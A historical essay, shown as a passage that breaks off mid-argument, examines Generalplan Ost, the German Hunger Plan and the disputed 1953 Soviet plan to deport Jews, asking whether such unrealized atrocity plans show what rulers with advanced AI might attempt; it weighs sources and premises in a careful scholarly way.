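# Atrocity plans that states could not carry out, and what they show about rulers with advanced AI

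## What an unrealized atrocity plan is and what it could prove

An atrocity plan is a written or ordered program to kill, starve or forcibly remove a civilian population. Governments have carried out some of these plans almost completely. Others never began or stopped after a small part was carried out, and historians know these unrealized plans mainly from drafts, minutes and speeches.

The best-known examples come from Germany during the Second World War. Planners in the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the police and the concentration camps, drafted plans to remove most of the population of Eastern Europe. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 453 22 June 1941*, gives 31 million people as the lowest figure in their drafts. A separate policy of 1941 was to feed Germany with food taken from people in the Soviet Union. Harrison (2017), in *Counting the Soviet Union’s War Dead*, writes that German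 planners expected up to 30 million of them to die.

Most of the people in those territories survived the occupation. In *Holocaust*, an essay in Eurozine, the historian Timothy Snyder estimates that the Germans killed about one civilian in ten in Ukraine and in Poland, one in five in Belarus and one in twenty-five in Russia. Those shares include Jews, who died at a far higher rate than their neighbors, so the share among non-Jews was lower. The war also uprooted many survivors. By Snyder's count, it killed or uprooted half the population of Soviet Belarus. Even so, the outcome fell short of the plans by tens of millions of people.

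If these rulers fell short of their plans only because they lacked the means, similar rulers might succeed once they had advanced AI, meaning systems able to do much of the work of clerks, analysts, police and soldiers.

### The inference and its premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The plan existed, and people with the power to order it meant it.
2. It stopped for want of means.
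3. Advanced AI would supply those means.
4. So similar rulers with such AI would attempt as much or more.

Historians of the period already make part of this argument. Harrison sees no reason to think that a victorious Germany would have fallen short of its target. But the condition Germany lacked in his account is victory, and an argument about AI needs a different one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* covers the part about the future. Its worst case is a fanatic in control of an intent-aligned AI, meaning a system that does whatever the person controlling it wants.

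The conclusion is about attempts, so it would hold even if a ruler tried and failed again. The word "similar" in it also assumes that someone with comparable aims will one day hold comparable power, which the German plans cannot show. If one of the premises fails, the conclusion loses the support of that particular plan but may still be true on other grounds.

### Four ways a plan stays unrealized

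The plan may never have been real. A forgery, a rumor or a memorandum by someone without authority can be mistaken for state policy. Premise 1 is then false, and we can't infer anything from the supposed plan about what the ruler wanted, even if the document reveals a lot about its author.

The planners may have had the men and trains they needed but held back because they feared retaliation, wanted the victims' labor or changed their minds. Premise 2 then fails, and greater means would usually change little. But a ruler who held back because the plan required too many resources may go ahead if it requires fewer, and a technology that does the work of thousands of officials could reduce the requirement considerably. Part of the argument therefore still holds when a ruler refuses for this reason.

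A state may have failed to carry out its plan because it lacked the means, and the argument needs cases of this kind. Early in 1941 Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the SS security police, wanted to expel 250,000 people by May from the Polish provinces that Germany had annexed. The SS moved 25,000. Tooze blames conditions in the territory that was to receive them and the German army's need for transport before its attack on the Soviet Union. Even this example is not clear-cut, because the trains existed and the army had priority in using them. Much of what looks like a lack of means is a state's decision to put other aims ahead of the atrocity.

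Finally, they may have lost the war. Defeat stops serious plans and idle ones alike, so we can't tell from it what would have happened next. The SS planners allowed 20 to 30 years for settling the East with Germans, but the Nazi state fell before most of that time had passed. AI would help a ruler in this position only if it helped him win the war, which would need separate evidence about warfare.

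Real cases mix these reasons. To starve Minsk, Kiev or Kharkov, the German army would have had to seal each city off from its countryside, and Tooze finds that it lacked the manpower. He also finds that officials on the spot saw no logic in antagonizing civilians during the fighting. The first reason is a lack of means and the second is a choice, and both affected the same people in the same months. Citing only the manpower shortage makes the case for premise 2 look stronger than it is.

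### Deciding and carrying out

"Want of means" here means a lack of state capacity, which is a state's ability to carry out its decisions through staff, information, transport, money and armed force. State capacity differs from a ruler's freedom to decide. *The autonomous power of the state*, by the sociologist Michael Mann (1984), distinguishes the two as infrastructural and despotic power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine, institutionalized negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and put decisions into effect throughout the territory.

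Taxation shows the difference. An emperor with unlimited despotic power can decree any tax, but may have no way of learning what a distant household earns. A modern democratic government needs its legislature to approve a tax, but can then assess and collect it at source from nearly everyone. According to Mann, no state could do that before about 1850.

In these terms, premise 1 is mostly about despotic power. It covers whether the people behind the plan could order such a thing and whether they wanted to. Premises 2 and 3 are about infrastructural power.

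Mann places Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union near a type he calls authoritarian, high in both despotic and infrastructural power. He adds that they probably gave up some infrastructural power for despotic power, and that neither mobilized its society in the war as fully as Britain did. So a dictatorship's freedom to give monstrous orders is poor evidence that it could carry them out. Mann was also writing about states governing their own territory. An army that has just arrived in a foreign country has less infrastructural power, because it does not know who lives where and depends on local people to find out.

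A state's reach also depends on whom it targets. In the same years and largely the same lands, Germany murdered some 5.7 million Jews. Snyder concludes that the Germans substantially realized the project to kill all Jews, while the project to destroy the Slavic populations was "only very partially implemented". Germany therefore did not lack means in general. Tooze's account of the starvation policy suggests part of the explanation. The only large groups that the Germans managed to kill simply by withholding food were people in captivity, above all Soviet prisoners of war, and minorities whom officials could pick out within the cities, above all Jews. A majority population spread over villages and forests was harder to starve. The comparison supports premise 1, since this regime did carry out an extermination when it could. It makes premise 2 harder to state, because the regime lacked means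 against a particular kind of target and had also put the murder of the Jews first.

Mann also observes that infrastructural power has grown over the long run of history, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no trend. If that is right, the next extremely despotic ruler will inherit better means than any earlier one had, which is the general form of the worry about AI. But the techniques that Mann credits for the growth, such as literacy, coinage and fast transport, belong to societies as a whole. They do not automatically tilt the balance between a state and its subjects, because people who want to hide or resist can use them too. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018), a later article on Mann's concepts, similarly claims that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but that it also runs in both directions between state and society.

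### The German conquests and the planning offices

Germany invaded Poland in September 1939 and divided it with the Soviet Union. It annexed the western provinces and ruled central Poland as an occupied territory, the General Government. In 1940 it conquered much of Western Europe. On 22 June 1941 it attacked the Soviet Union with some 3 million men, and by the autumn of 1942 its armies stood outside Leningrad, on the Volga at Stalingrad and in the Caucasus. The war turned against Germany that winter, so it had about a year and a half to pursue its plans for Soviet land while its power in the East was still growing.

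The conquest was meant to gain Lebensraum, or "living space". German nationalists had long held that the country needed land in the East to settle and farm. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Hitler saw the western Soviet Union as Germany's natural colony and wanted its farmland for an industrial Germany while Soviet cities starved. He compared the project to the settlement of the American West. Tooze writes that the basic assumption of all SS territorial planning from 1939 onward was that the great majority of the existing population had to be removed.

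Two offices under Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, did most of this planning. The Reich Security Main Office (RSHA), led by Heydrich, ran the security police and the intelligence service. The other, known as the RKF, was Himmler's office as Reich Commissioner for the Strengthening of Germandom, a post Hitler gave him in October 1939. It resettled ethnic Germans from abroad and planned colonies for them. Its chief planner was Konrad Meyer, a professor of agronomy. The two offices' planning from 1940 to 1943 is known as Generalplan Ost, or General Plan East.

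The starvation policy, which historians call the Hunger Plan, came from Herbert Backe, a state secretary in the agriculture ministry, not from the SS. The armed forces and the main civilian ministries agreed to it. Thousands of officials received written instructions that referred to the plan, whereas the SS kept its settlement plans secret. These two rather different kinds of backing both bear on premise 1.

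The main dates, mostly from Tooze, are these:

- 1939–1940: An early SS plan sets the goal of deporting 1 million Jews and 3.4 million Poles from the annexed provinces.
- 2 May 1941: State secretaries from the main ministries meet the armed forces' chief economic expert, General Georg Thomas, and accept that "many millions" will starve.
- 21 June 1941: On the eve of the invasion, Himmler tells the RKF to outline a plan for the whole of the East. Meyer presents a first sketch on 15 July.
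- Second half of 1941: The RSHA works on another draft. Other parts of the government attack it so fiercely that the task goes back to Meyer.
- 20 January 1942: Heydrich hosts senior officials at a villa on the Wannsee in Berlin. They approve a program to murder Europe's Jews that, as the German history archive GHDI notes, was already well under way.
- May to July 1942: Meyer finishes his final draft, and Himmler approves it after consulting Hitler.
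- 18–19 July 1942: Himmler orders a trial "evacuation" of the Poles around Zamość, in the General Government. The SS gives it up by the summer of 1943.

Within about two years the planners raised their target from 4.4 million people in annexed Poland to at least 31 million across the East, though the results stayed small. The larger figure excludes Jews. Tooze describes euphoria among the SS staffs at the news of the coming invasion of the Soviet Union, which seemed to offer room for the plans that had failed in Poland.

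This could support the last two words of the conclusion, "or more", because the planners raised their aims as soon as they expected greater means. It could also show that their figures no longer bore any relation to what they were able to do. The office had missed a target by nine-tenths and then planned for several times as many people, so its plans are not a reliable guide to what it would have done. The trial run at Zamość counts somewhat against this second reading. Himmler's men met armed resistance there and tens of thousands of Poles escaped into the forests, yet the SS still committed thousands of police, troops and auxiliaries who were needed elsewhere in the war. That suggests the SS meant to carry out the plan, but one district is limited evidence of what it would have done across a continent.

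### The order of the checks

Whether an unrealized plan is evidence about future rulers depends on the answers to five questions. Their order matters because asking what stopped a plan makes sense only if someone made it.

1. Did the plan exist? A surviving order or draft is better evidence than a memoir, and a memoir is better than a rumor. The story that Stalin meant to deport the Soviet Jews in 1953 has to get past this question before any other.

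2. Who stood behind it? A draft by a professor of agronomy is one thing, and the same draft with Himmler's approval is another. Objections from rival offices count as well, since they show that the state had not made up its mind.

3. How much of it did the state carry out? The answer is the realized share, the part of the stated target that the state reached, and it has to be a range because both numbers are uncertain. In annexed Poland the SS had displaced 305,000 people by the end of 1940, about 7 percent of the 4.4 million in the early plan. Snyder gives half a million non-Jewish Poles expelled from the annexed lands, nearly 15 percent of the 3.4 million Poles on the list. The second figure is twice the first because it covers a different group and is not limited to 1940.

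4. What stopped it? The thing to look for is the binding limit, the obstacle whose removal would have let the plan go further, other things being equal. There may be more than one. With all the trains he wanted, Heydrich would still have been sending people into a General Government that was in no condition to take them.

5. Would AI remove that obstacle? This depends heavily on what the obstacle was. A system that could track people across a countryside might have helped the police around Zamość. It would not have given Heydrich the army's trains in the spring of 1941.

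## What Generalplan Ost proposed and who stood behind it

Generalplan Ost was a series of drafts. Heinemann, Oberkrome and colleagues count five versions between 1940 and 1943 in *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung*, the catalogue of a 2006 exhibition on the planners. Four came from Himmler's settlement office, the RKF, and one from the RSHA. They differ in area, in numbers and in what the SS would have done with the inhabitants, and some had much stronger backing than others. Evidence that one draft was approved therefore doesn't show that the larger numbers in another draft were approved too.

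### The five versions

Meyer's department at the RKF finished the first version in the first half of 1940. It covered only the Polish provinces that Germany had annexed. According to Christoph Kamissek, on the education site Lernen aus der Geschichte, the planners wanted to deport 3.4 million Poles and replace them with a similar number of Germans, whose farms would form a deep defensive belt. The text survives and takes up eight pages in *Konrad Meyers Erster "Generalplan Ost" (April/Mai 1940)* (1985).

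The SS took this version furthest and began the expulsions at once. Heinemann and her co-authors put the number of non-Jewish Poles driven from their homes to make room for settlers at about 800,000. That would be nearly a quarter of the target, compared with the 15 percent implied by Snyder's figure. But the 800,000 covers all of occupied Poland, while the plan dealt only with the annexed part.

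Meyer's sketch of July 1941 was the second version of the plan. It added the General Government and the regions just east of it, according to the historian Heinemann in *Wissenschaft, Planung, Umvolkung* (2003). That month Meyer also asked Berlin University for two more assistants because his staff could not manage the work. Two larger drafts replaced the July sketch within a year.

The RSHA wrote the first of them, which Heinemann dates to November 1941. Historians have never found a copy. As Kamissek describes it, the RSHA meant to push the edge of German settlement 1,000 kilometers east and take in the Baltic states, Belarus, parts of Ukraine, the Leningrad region and Crimea. Ten million Germans would move in over 30 years. The SS would expel 31 million inhabitants and keep 14 million as forced laborers.

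Meyer's memorandum of June 1942 is what most people now mean by Generalplan Ost. Its full title refers to the legal, economic and spatial foundations for building up the East. It survives, and a facsimile is available online. Meyer allowed 25 years to Germanize the annexed provinces, the General Government and parts of the Baltic, Ukraine and the Leningrad region. He proposed to concentrate settlement in three large zones, one between the Memel and Narew rivers, one around Leningrad and one near the Black Sea, with a chain of 36 fortified strongpoints between them. He estimated that the plan would need 4.8 million settlers.

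He also changed the treatment of the inhabitants, writing that Germany needed their labor and so would have to pacify them. Outside the annexed provinces, the SS would stop "evacuating" people to clear land and instead move them onto the fields of Soviet collective and state farms and give them title to the soil. Taken by itself, this passage describes a much milder scheme than the RSHA's.

After reading the memorandum, Himmler asked for a single plan that also covered Bohemia and Moravia, Alsace-Lorraine and two Slovenian regions. He ordered the complete Germanization of Estonia, Latvia and the General Government, and cut the timetable to 20 years. Meyer's staff worked on this General Settlement Plan from the summer of 1942 but never finished it. Fragments survive, along with a table of contents from 9 November 1942 that shows which expert was writing each part. The office formally stopped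 the work in the second half of 1943, though some of it continued until the end of the war.

### Reading a lost draft through its critic

Historians know the RSHA version mainly from a long memorandum by Erhard Wetzel, an official at the rival Reich Ministry for the Occupied Eastern Territories, which was responsible for civil administration in the conquered Soviet lands. The ministry received the draft for comment, and Wetzel completed his memorandum on 27 April 1942. The Military Wiki translates its title as "Opinion and Ideas Regarding the General Plan for the East of the Reichsführer-SS" and notes that officials deliberately destroyed nearly all the wartime files on the plan shortly before the defeat. It also claims that no copy of the plan survives, which fits the RSHA draft but cannot be right for the June 1942 memorandum.

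Although Wetzel was a critic of the plan, he is a good source for its main figures. He wrote within about six months of the draft, for use inside the government, and had nothing to gain from inventing totals that the RSHA could contradict. He is a weaker source for the reasoning behind the figures, because a critic reports what he wants to discuss and can leave out the rest.

By these figures, the region had 45 million non-German inhabitants, and the plan would have removed 31 million of them, about seven in ten. With 14 million forced laborers and 10 million German settlers, the region would have ended up with 24 million people, little more than half as many as before.

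Wetzel checked the RSHA's starting population figure and noted that it was correct only if the region's 5 to 6 million Jews had been "eliminated" before the evacuation. Counting the Jews, whom the RSHA had left out, he put the region's population at 50 to 51 million.

In that remark, made three months after the Wannsee meeting, an official in a competing ministry treated the disappearance of millions of Jews as a matter of getting the figures right. Meyer's office also assumed that the Jews would be gone. Heinemann writes that its drafts hardly mention Jews because the planners expected the "Jewish problem" to have been solved long before the settlement was complete.

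### Whether removal meant killing

Historians use different terms for what would have happened to the 31 million. In 2003 Heinemann wrote that the RSHA had coolly calculated their annihilation. In the catalogue they published three years later, she and her colleagues wrote "deported or murdered". Kamissek writes of expulsion, but adds that the brutality of the expulsions in Poland shows that the SS also expected hunger, disease and forced labor to reduce the numbers. Müller (2022), in *Wissenschaft plant Kriegsverbrechen*, writes that Germany would have deported or killed 30 to 40 million people over 25 to 30 years.

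They all agree that millions would have died, but disagree about whether death was the purpose, an expected result or something in between. The RSHA text that might have settled this has not survived.

The text of the June 1942 memorandum, at least, can be examined, but it does not contain the words "annihilation" or "starvation". Meyer listed each region's existing population and the population he wanted, and for the Leningrad region alone his target was three million lower. He did not explain where these people would go, but he foresaw huge forced-labor projects and the emptying of cities. From this, Heinemann concludes that the memorandum tacitly presupposed mass death. Heinemann (2021), in *Raumordnung im Nationalsozialismus*, estimates that full implementation would have meant the murder of several million people. This estimate is far below 31 million, but it refers to Meyer's text,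 not the RSHA's.

The main evidence that the planners did not mean every removal as a killing is that they wanted to keep laborers. The RSHA reserved 14 million people for work, and Meyer offered land titles to some of those he displaced. Wetzel also wrote of Jews as "eliminated" and of the others as "evacuated", but this is weak evidence because German offices regularly used words like "resettlement" as cover for murder.

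What had already happened to the Jews is a better guide. As late as 1939 the SS was still considering various schemes to expel them, and Kamissek argues that the failure of these schemes was decisive in the turn to murder. So an early plan to expel a population did not mean that its members would live. If 31 million people had been driven toward land that could not feed them, the officials in charge would have faced the same kind of failure on a larger scale. We can only guess what they would have done next, but their record makes it reasonable to guess that they would have turned to murder again.

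Premise 1 does not depend on this dispute, since forced removal is an atrocity either way. But the dispute does limit what anyone can claim about the ruler's aims. There is good evidence that he wanted to remove 31 million people, but not that he had firmly decided to kill them all.

### Too few Germans

The planners needed people to put in the emptied land. Their own figures look like this:

| Version | Settlers needed | Period | Average per year |
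|---|---|---|---|
| RSHA, November 1941 | 10 million | 30 years | 333,000 |
| Meyer, June 1942 | 4.8 million | 25 years | 192,000 |

Meyer counted 5.6 million possible settlers against the 4.8 million he needed, which gave him a surplus of 800,000 on paper. The surplus would disappear if one in seven of these people stayed at home, and Meyer had no evidence that they would all go. His count included farmers from Germany and ethnic Germans from abroad, but he could reach 5.6 million only by adding many people who were not German, including "Germanic" settlers from other countries, members of the Baltic peoples and Gorals, who are highlanders from southern Poland.

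Meyer admitted in the memorandum that the size of the East forced Germany to find new forms of settlement that matched the space to the number of Germans available. This is why the plan used zones and strongpoints. A chain of fortified towns needs far fewer colonists than a countryside full of German farms, so Meyer could claim a huge territory with less than half the settlers the RSHA had planned for.

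He also reduced the number of Germans needed in the annexed Polish provinces by changing what counted as a German region. Germans had to hold the land and fill the ranks of the self-employed, the officials, the white-collar staff and the better-placed workers. He expected a population of 7.2 million there and needed 4 million Germans, or about 56 percent. The remaining 3.2 million could be Poles, provided they worked for others.

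By January 1944, according to Heinemann and colleagues, 353,000 ethnic Germans from abroad and 370,000 people from Germany proper were living in the annexed provinces as settlers. Spread over four years, that is about 180,000 a year, close to the rate Meyer needed. But these provinces were next to Germany, and the supply of ethnic Germans from abroad was finite. The SS was already moving some of them twice. In March 1941 it moved the 45,000 Germans of Lithuania to western Poland, and from July 1942 it sent 22,000 of them back to colonize Lithuania.

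The SS could also increase the number of Germans available by changing who counted as German. By 1944 it had entered 2.8 million people in Poland on a German People's List, which sorted them into four categories by how suitable they seemed for Germanization. Racial examiners inspected another 1.5 million people of foreign nationality across Europe. Reclassification could make a Polish family German on paper without moving anybody, but it also undermined the plan's aim of replacing the local population.

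In the summer of 1942, Himmler made the shortage of settlers worse by setting a 20-year deadline and enlarging the territory. Settling even the original 4.8 million in that time would have required 240,000 people a year. Heinemann names the gap between the settlers needed and the people willing to go as one reason the office gave up the General Settlement Plan.

A lack of colonists, however, limits colonization much more than it limits expulsion or killing. The SS could drive people out of a district without having anyone to replace them. The shortage of colonists is good evidence that Germany could not have Germanized the East as the planners' maps showed, but only weak evidence that it would have left the inhabitants alone.

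### Who gave the plan its authority

Hitler gave the SS its mandate. He made Himmler Reich Commissioner one day after telling the Reichstag, the German parliament, that he would reorder the ethnic map of Europe, and he later extended the post from annexed Poland to other conquered territories. So the RKF was doing work he had ordered, but ordering Germanization did not mean approving the plan's figure of 31 million or its 25-year period. Tooze states that Himmler consulted Hitler before approving the June 1942 draft, which is the best evidence of Hitler's involvement in the plan itself. Hitler therefore probably agreed with the general idea, but this does not show that he studied the numbers or ordered anyone to carry them out.

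Himmler's support is much better documented. He chose Meyer, commissioned the drafts and let Meyer pick experts regardless of their military service, a real concession in wartime. After reading the June memorandum, he sent back changes, and every important one made the plan larger or faster, which suggests that he did more than tolerate it. Other leaders at least knew of the work. When Meyer opened an exhibition on planning in the East in March 1941, his audience included Heydrich and Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the Nazi party.

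The German Research Foundation (DFG), which financed much of the country's academic research, gave Meyer 26,370 Reichsmarks between 1935 and the middle of 1941. From July 1941 to the end of the war it gave him 510,000 for planning research, at a time when a researcher with a doctorate cost about 6,000 a year. Heinemann calculates that the grant for 1942 alone took up 2.5 percent of the foundation's annual budget, a very large share for one project.

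The grants show that respected scholars treated the plan as normal scientific work. Geographers, lawyers and financial experts took part, and some of them studied practical questions such as where to find clay for bricks. But the grants are weaker evidence of independent approval than they appear. Rudolf Mentzel, the foundation's president, was an SS man who had led a battalion in the same Göttingen regiment where Meyer was a training officer. He often approved applications within days and let Meyer spend half of each year's grant as he liked. The foundation was still approving grants in the summer of 1944, long after the planning had officially ended, which suggests that the payments had little to do with whether anyone expected to use the results.

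Not all the ministries supported the SS. Wetzel's memorandum, whose title attributes the plan to Himmler personally, is the best-known of their attacks on the RSHA draft. Wetzel disputed the draft's population figures as a colleague checking another office's calculations, without rejecting its purpose. The dispute shows that the government had not agreed on one plan for the East, or on who should write it, but it is not evidence that a ministry was defending the inhabitants.

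The most famous figure, 31 million, comes from the RSHA draft, which other offices attacked and Meyer's work replaced. Himmler is on record approving Meyer's June 1942 memorandum, which never gave a total for the people who would disappear. The two plans are closer in scale than this suggests, because Himmler's demand for the complete Germanization of whole countries moved Meyer's plan back toward the RSHA's. Premise 1 is strongest as the modest claim that the head of the SS, acting under a mandate from Hitler, seriously wanted to Germanize most of the region between Germany and Leningrad and accepted that millions of people would disappear as a result.

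### The trial and the rediscovery

The first court to judge the plan in public released its author, Meyer. In 1947 American prosecutors at Nuremberg charged him and other SS resettlement officials with war crimes and crimes against humanity, including forced resettlement, plunder and the kidnapping of children. Meyer's lawyers presented him as a scholar, and his former staff supported them. Erhard Mäding, who had worked on the drafts, testified that the plan concerned only the annexed provinces and would have raised the living standards of the Poles who stayed there. Heinemann calls the claim that it covered only those provinces a plain lie for the versions of 1941 to 1943. Josef Umlauf, a town planner, described the plan as a wishful picture that could never have worked. The geographer Walter Christaller called the department a refuge for anti-fascists.

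Meyer said that he had deliberately written the June 1942 memorandum at his university institute to stress its theoretical character. He claimed that it consisted mostly of estimates of labor and money and was meant to warn against utopias. His account had a small basis, since he told Himmler in the letter sent with the text in 1942 that the institute had done the groundwork. But in the same letter he named staff of his SS planning office as contributors, and the DFG had awarded its first grant expressly for planning work for the RKF.

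On 10 March 1948 the tribunal acquitted Meyer of both main charges. It convicted him only of belonging to the SS and sentenced him to time served. The judges reasoned that nobody had put the June 1942 plan into effect. Heinemann objects that they ignored the parts the SS had begun, including the expulsions around Zamość, the strongpoints in the occupied Soviet Union and the gathering of ethnic Germans into settlements in Crimea and near Zhytomyr. Meyer had inspected these projects in person, which suggests he was more than a theorist.

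Meyer's acquittal is almost no evidence about intent. A criminal court has to ask what a defendant did and what harm followed, so a plan's failure can count in his favor. The argument about future rulers concerns what a regime would do with greater means, and the fact that it never got the chance is no reassurance about that. The acquittal did help Meyer's career, and by 1956 he was a professor of regional planning in Hanover.

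The documents came out slowly. Wetzel's memorandum was published in the 1950s, and *Der Generalplan Ost* (Heiber, 1958) covered the subject in 45 pages of a leading German journal of contemporary history. Meyer's plan of 1940 followed in 1985. In 1993 Mechtild Rössler and Sabine Schleiermacher edited a volume of essays on the plan, with a long survey of the gaps in the sources and a study of Meyer's trial. A year later the Polish historian Czesław Madajczyk published a large collection of the documents, including the June 1942 memorandum. He found the same three elements in every version of the plan: mass deportation on racial grounds, settlement by Germans and other "Germanic" people, and enslavement of those who remained.

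Heinemann's main contribution was to trace the plan's grants through the DFG's files. She matched the grants' dates to those of the drafts, which made it much harder to argue that the plan had been a professor's private exercise.

She also warns that writers often use "Generalplan Ost" for every Nazi scheme to resettle the East, which affects the numbers they give. In 2008, when Humboldt University, the successor of Meyer's university, showed the exhibition on the plan, a Berlin newspaper reported that the university's scholars had recommended murdering and expelling 25 million people. In a book that the same university published, Müller gives 30 to 40 million and attributes the plan to Meyer's office. The 31 million in Wetzel's memorandum came from the RSHA.

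## Did a plan exist to deport Soviet Jews in 1953?

According to a widely held account, Joseph Stalin planned in the last weeks of his life to deport the Jews of the European Soviet Union, about 2 million people, to Siberia, Central Asia or the Far East, and his death on 5 March 1953 saved them. Historians have found no order or list of deportees, and nothing comparable to the drafts, letters and criticism from a rival ministry that document Generalplan Ost. So we have to judge whether the plan existed from testimony, related documents and gaps in the archives.

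### The Doctors' Plot

Stalin's government had turned against Soviet Jews well before 1953. The historian Vladimir Naumov (2005), in *Разгром еврейского антифашистского комитета* ("The Destruction of the Jewish Anti-Fascist Committee"), dates the anti-Jewish policy from the mid-1940s. The committee had sought support abroad for the Soviet war effort. In August 1952, after a secret trial, the state executed several of the committee's leading members, including the Yiddish writers Peretz Markish and David Bergelson.

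On 1 December 1952 Stalin told the Presidium, the ruling body of the Communist Party, that every Jew was a nationalist and an agent of American intelligence, and that there were many Jewish nationalists among doctors. Vyacheslav Malyshev, a deputy head of the government, wrote this in his diary, which Naumov quotes.

By January 1953 the security police were holding a group of Kremlin doctors and torturing them for confessions. On 13 January the party newspaper Pravda announced that a "terrorist group of doctors" had been killing public figures by sabotaging their treatment. According to Mosaic's *Stalin's Last Days and His Plans for Soviet Jews* (2016), nine doctors had confessed, six of them Jewish. A press campaign followed. The Forward's *Killers in White Gowns* describes how patients refused to see Jewish doctors, employers across the country dismissed Jews, and Jewish children came home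 from school bruised.

A month after Stalin died, Pravda carried a statement by Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, clearing the doctors. Clarfield (2002), in *The Soviet "Doctors' Plot"*, counts seven Jews among the nine doctors, while Mosaic counts six. Historians agree on nearly all of these events but disagree about what Stalin meant to do next.

### Testimony, rumor and a camp order

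The best-placed witness was P. K. Ponomarenko, who sat on the Presidium in early 1953 and later became Soviet ambassador to Poland. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency published his account in *Stalin's Plan to Deport All Russian Jews Confirmed by Soviet Envoy*. He reportedly said that in February 1953 Stalin called in 25 members of the Presidium and announced that he would send all Russian Jews to Birobidzhan, the Jewish autonomous region in the Far East. In his account, Marshal Voroshilov objected, and Stalin died in a fit of rage.

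Ponomarenko was in a position to know, but we do not have his own words. He spoke to Polish Communist journalists, a Paris newspaper published a version of what he told them, and JTA repeated it. The story's ending also makes it less credible, because Stalin had his stroke alone at his country house.

JTA's *Behind the Headlines How Stalin's Plan to Annihilate USSR Jews Was Thwarted* gave a more elaborate version, in which the doctors' trial would open on 6 March and give the signal for mass pogroms, after which the police would send the survivors to camps in the Arctic to die. A third report, JTA's *Moscow Deports Jews from Strategic Areas Considers Them Risks*, estimated that about 30,000 Jews had already been deported to Birobidzhan in 1950 and 1951. That estimate came from refugees whose testimony had been collected by Radio Free Europe, an American-funded broadcaster. Refugees could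 describe what had happened to people they knew, but they had little means of counting deportees across a whole country. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that Stalin had decided to move 2 million people.

Most of the other witnesses knew the plan only as a rumor, and many recorded it decades later. Ihil Shraibman, in Moldova, told Centropa, an oral history project, that people spoke of trains ready to take Jews to the Far East, supposedly to protect them from popular anger. He could not say whether it was true. Leonid Aptekar told Centropa that nobody could ignore the rumor, because everyone knew how the police had forced the Chechens and Crimean Tatars onto trains in a single night.

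Aptekar's reason explains why people believed the story, but it also explains how it could have spread without a plan. The historian Diana Dumitru makes this point in Ukrainian Jewish Encounter's *No direct evidence yet of Stalin's planned deportation of the Jews*. Later in 1953, Beria ordered officials to replace Russians in leading posts in Latvia, and a rumor immediately spread that the government would soon deport every Russian there. Soviet citizens knew deportation as a collective punishment and expected it when the government turned on a group.

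Writers who believe the plan existed, including Arkady Vaksberg and Yakov Etinger, also cite reports of lists of Jews, waiting freight trains and newly built barracks. Dumitru objects that a story about train cars on a siding is not a document. Railways routinely keep empty cars on sidings, and a frightened passer-by could not have known where they were going. The witnesses also disagree about the destination, naming Birobidzhan, Siberia, Central Asia or the Arctic. Some variation is natural in accounts of a secret operation, but it means that people who heard of a deportation did not necessarily hear of the same plan, and those who did may have heard it from one another.

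Brent and Naumov's *Stalin's Last Crime* (2003) traces how Stalin himself assembled the false evidence against the doctors. According to the Publishers Weekly review of the book, he was planning hundreds of thousands more arrests. *Stalin and the Jews*, a review in the Washington Examiner, treats the affair as a pretext for wholesale deportation and another mass murder.

Brent and Naumov also cite an order to build new camps. An official order could be better evidence than any of the rumors, but new camps fit a wave of arrests at least as well as they fit a deportation. The Soviet state used camps mainly for people it had arrested and sentenced, while it sent the peoples it deported, whole families at a time, to settlements under police supervision. Jewish Currents' *Did Stalin's Death Save Soviet Jews* describes a later public discussion in which Brent acknowledged that there was no absolute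 proof of a deportation plan. Joshua Rubenstein, author of *The Last Days of Stalin*, agreed.

### The letter to Pravda

In many versions of the story, prominent Jews were to ask the government to move Soviet Jews east. A letter with that request would be the closest thing to a written plan. Party officials did prepare a collective letter that winter, and they wanted more than 50 well-known Jews to sign it, including the physicist Lev Landau and the violinist David Oistrakh. Ludmila Dymerskaya-Tsigelman (2005) prints the two surviving drafts in *Незабываемый 1953-й* ("The Unforgettable 1953").

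Officials sent the January draft to Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, on the 29th. Its signatories were to condemn the doctors, demand their "most merciless punishment" and admit that some Soviet Jews still held nationalist views, but also describe the great majority of Jews as friends of the Russian people. The draft was in the archive by 2 February.

Dmitry Shepilov, the editor of Pravda, sent the February draft to the party's propaganda chief on the 20th. It no longer included the demand for merciless punishment. It consisted mostly of attacks on Israel, Zionism and Jewish millionaires, and ended with a proposal for a newspaper for Jewish readers in the Soviet Union and abroad.

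Neither draft contains a request for deportation. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that the letter was meant to prepare the way for one, but weaker evidence about Stalin's intentions in general. Dymerskaya-Tsigelman thinks he wanted the letter to show the world that the state was trying the doctors as criminals, not as Jews. A letter written for that purpose would have included friendly words about Jews whatever he planned to do to them afterward.

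In 2001 Etinger, a former camp prisoner and the adopted son of one of the accused doctors, published a third letter in his memoirs. Its Jewish signatories ask other Jews to wash away their shame by working in Eastern Siberia, the Far East and the Far North. If it were genuine, the letter would nearly settle whether a deportation plan existed. But Etinger obtained the text by chance, and no archival copy supports it.

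The wording is suspicious too. The letter opens with "Dear brothers and sisters", which echoes Stalin's wartime broadcast. Dymerskaya-Tsigelman thinks this sounds more like parody than party prose, and she doubts that Pravda would have printed an appeal from Jews to other Jews. But another researcher, Fyodor Lyass, accepts the letter as the real first draft.

The behavior of the people asked to sign is partial evidence of what the text proposed. The novelist Vasily Grossman signed at Pravda's offices. His friend Semyon Lipkin later wrote that Grossman had decided the deaths of a few could save their unfortunate people. As Dymerskaya-Tsigelman argues, this reasoning fits the January draft, which demanded that the doctors be punished, but makes no sense for a petition to deport all Soviet Jews.

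The writer Ilya Ehrenburg wrote to Stalin on 3 February to ask whether the collective letter should be published. He warned that a statement by people who had only their Jewish origin in common would feed anti-Soviet propaganda. In his memoirs, he recalled that Stalin had not had time to do what he wanted. In context, this remark is about the collective letter, though on its own it can sound like a reference to deportation.

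### The archival case and the replies

Gennady Kostyrchenko, who has worked extensively in the party and security archives, is the main critic of the claim that a deportation was planned. In a 1994 book he left open whether the doctors' trial would have led to a deportation, a purge of the leadership or both, but in 2001 he called the deportation a myth. Samson Madievski's review of Kostyrchenko's *Tajnaja politika Sztálina* ("Stalin's Secret Policy", 2001) sets out Kostyrchenko's reasons.

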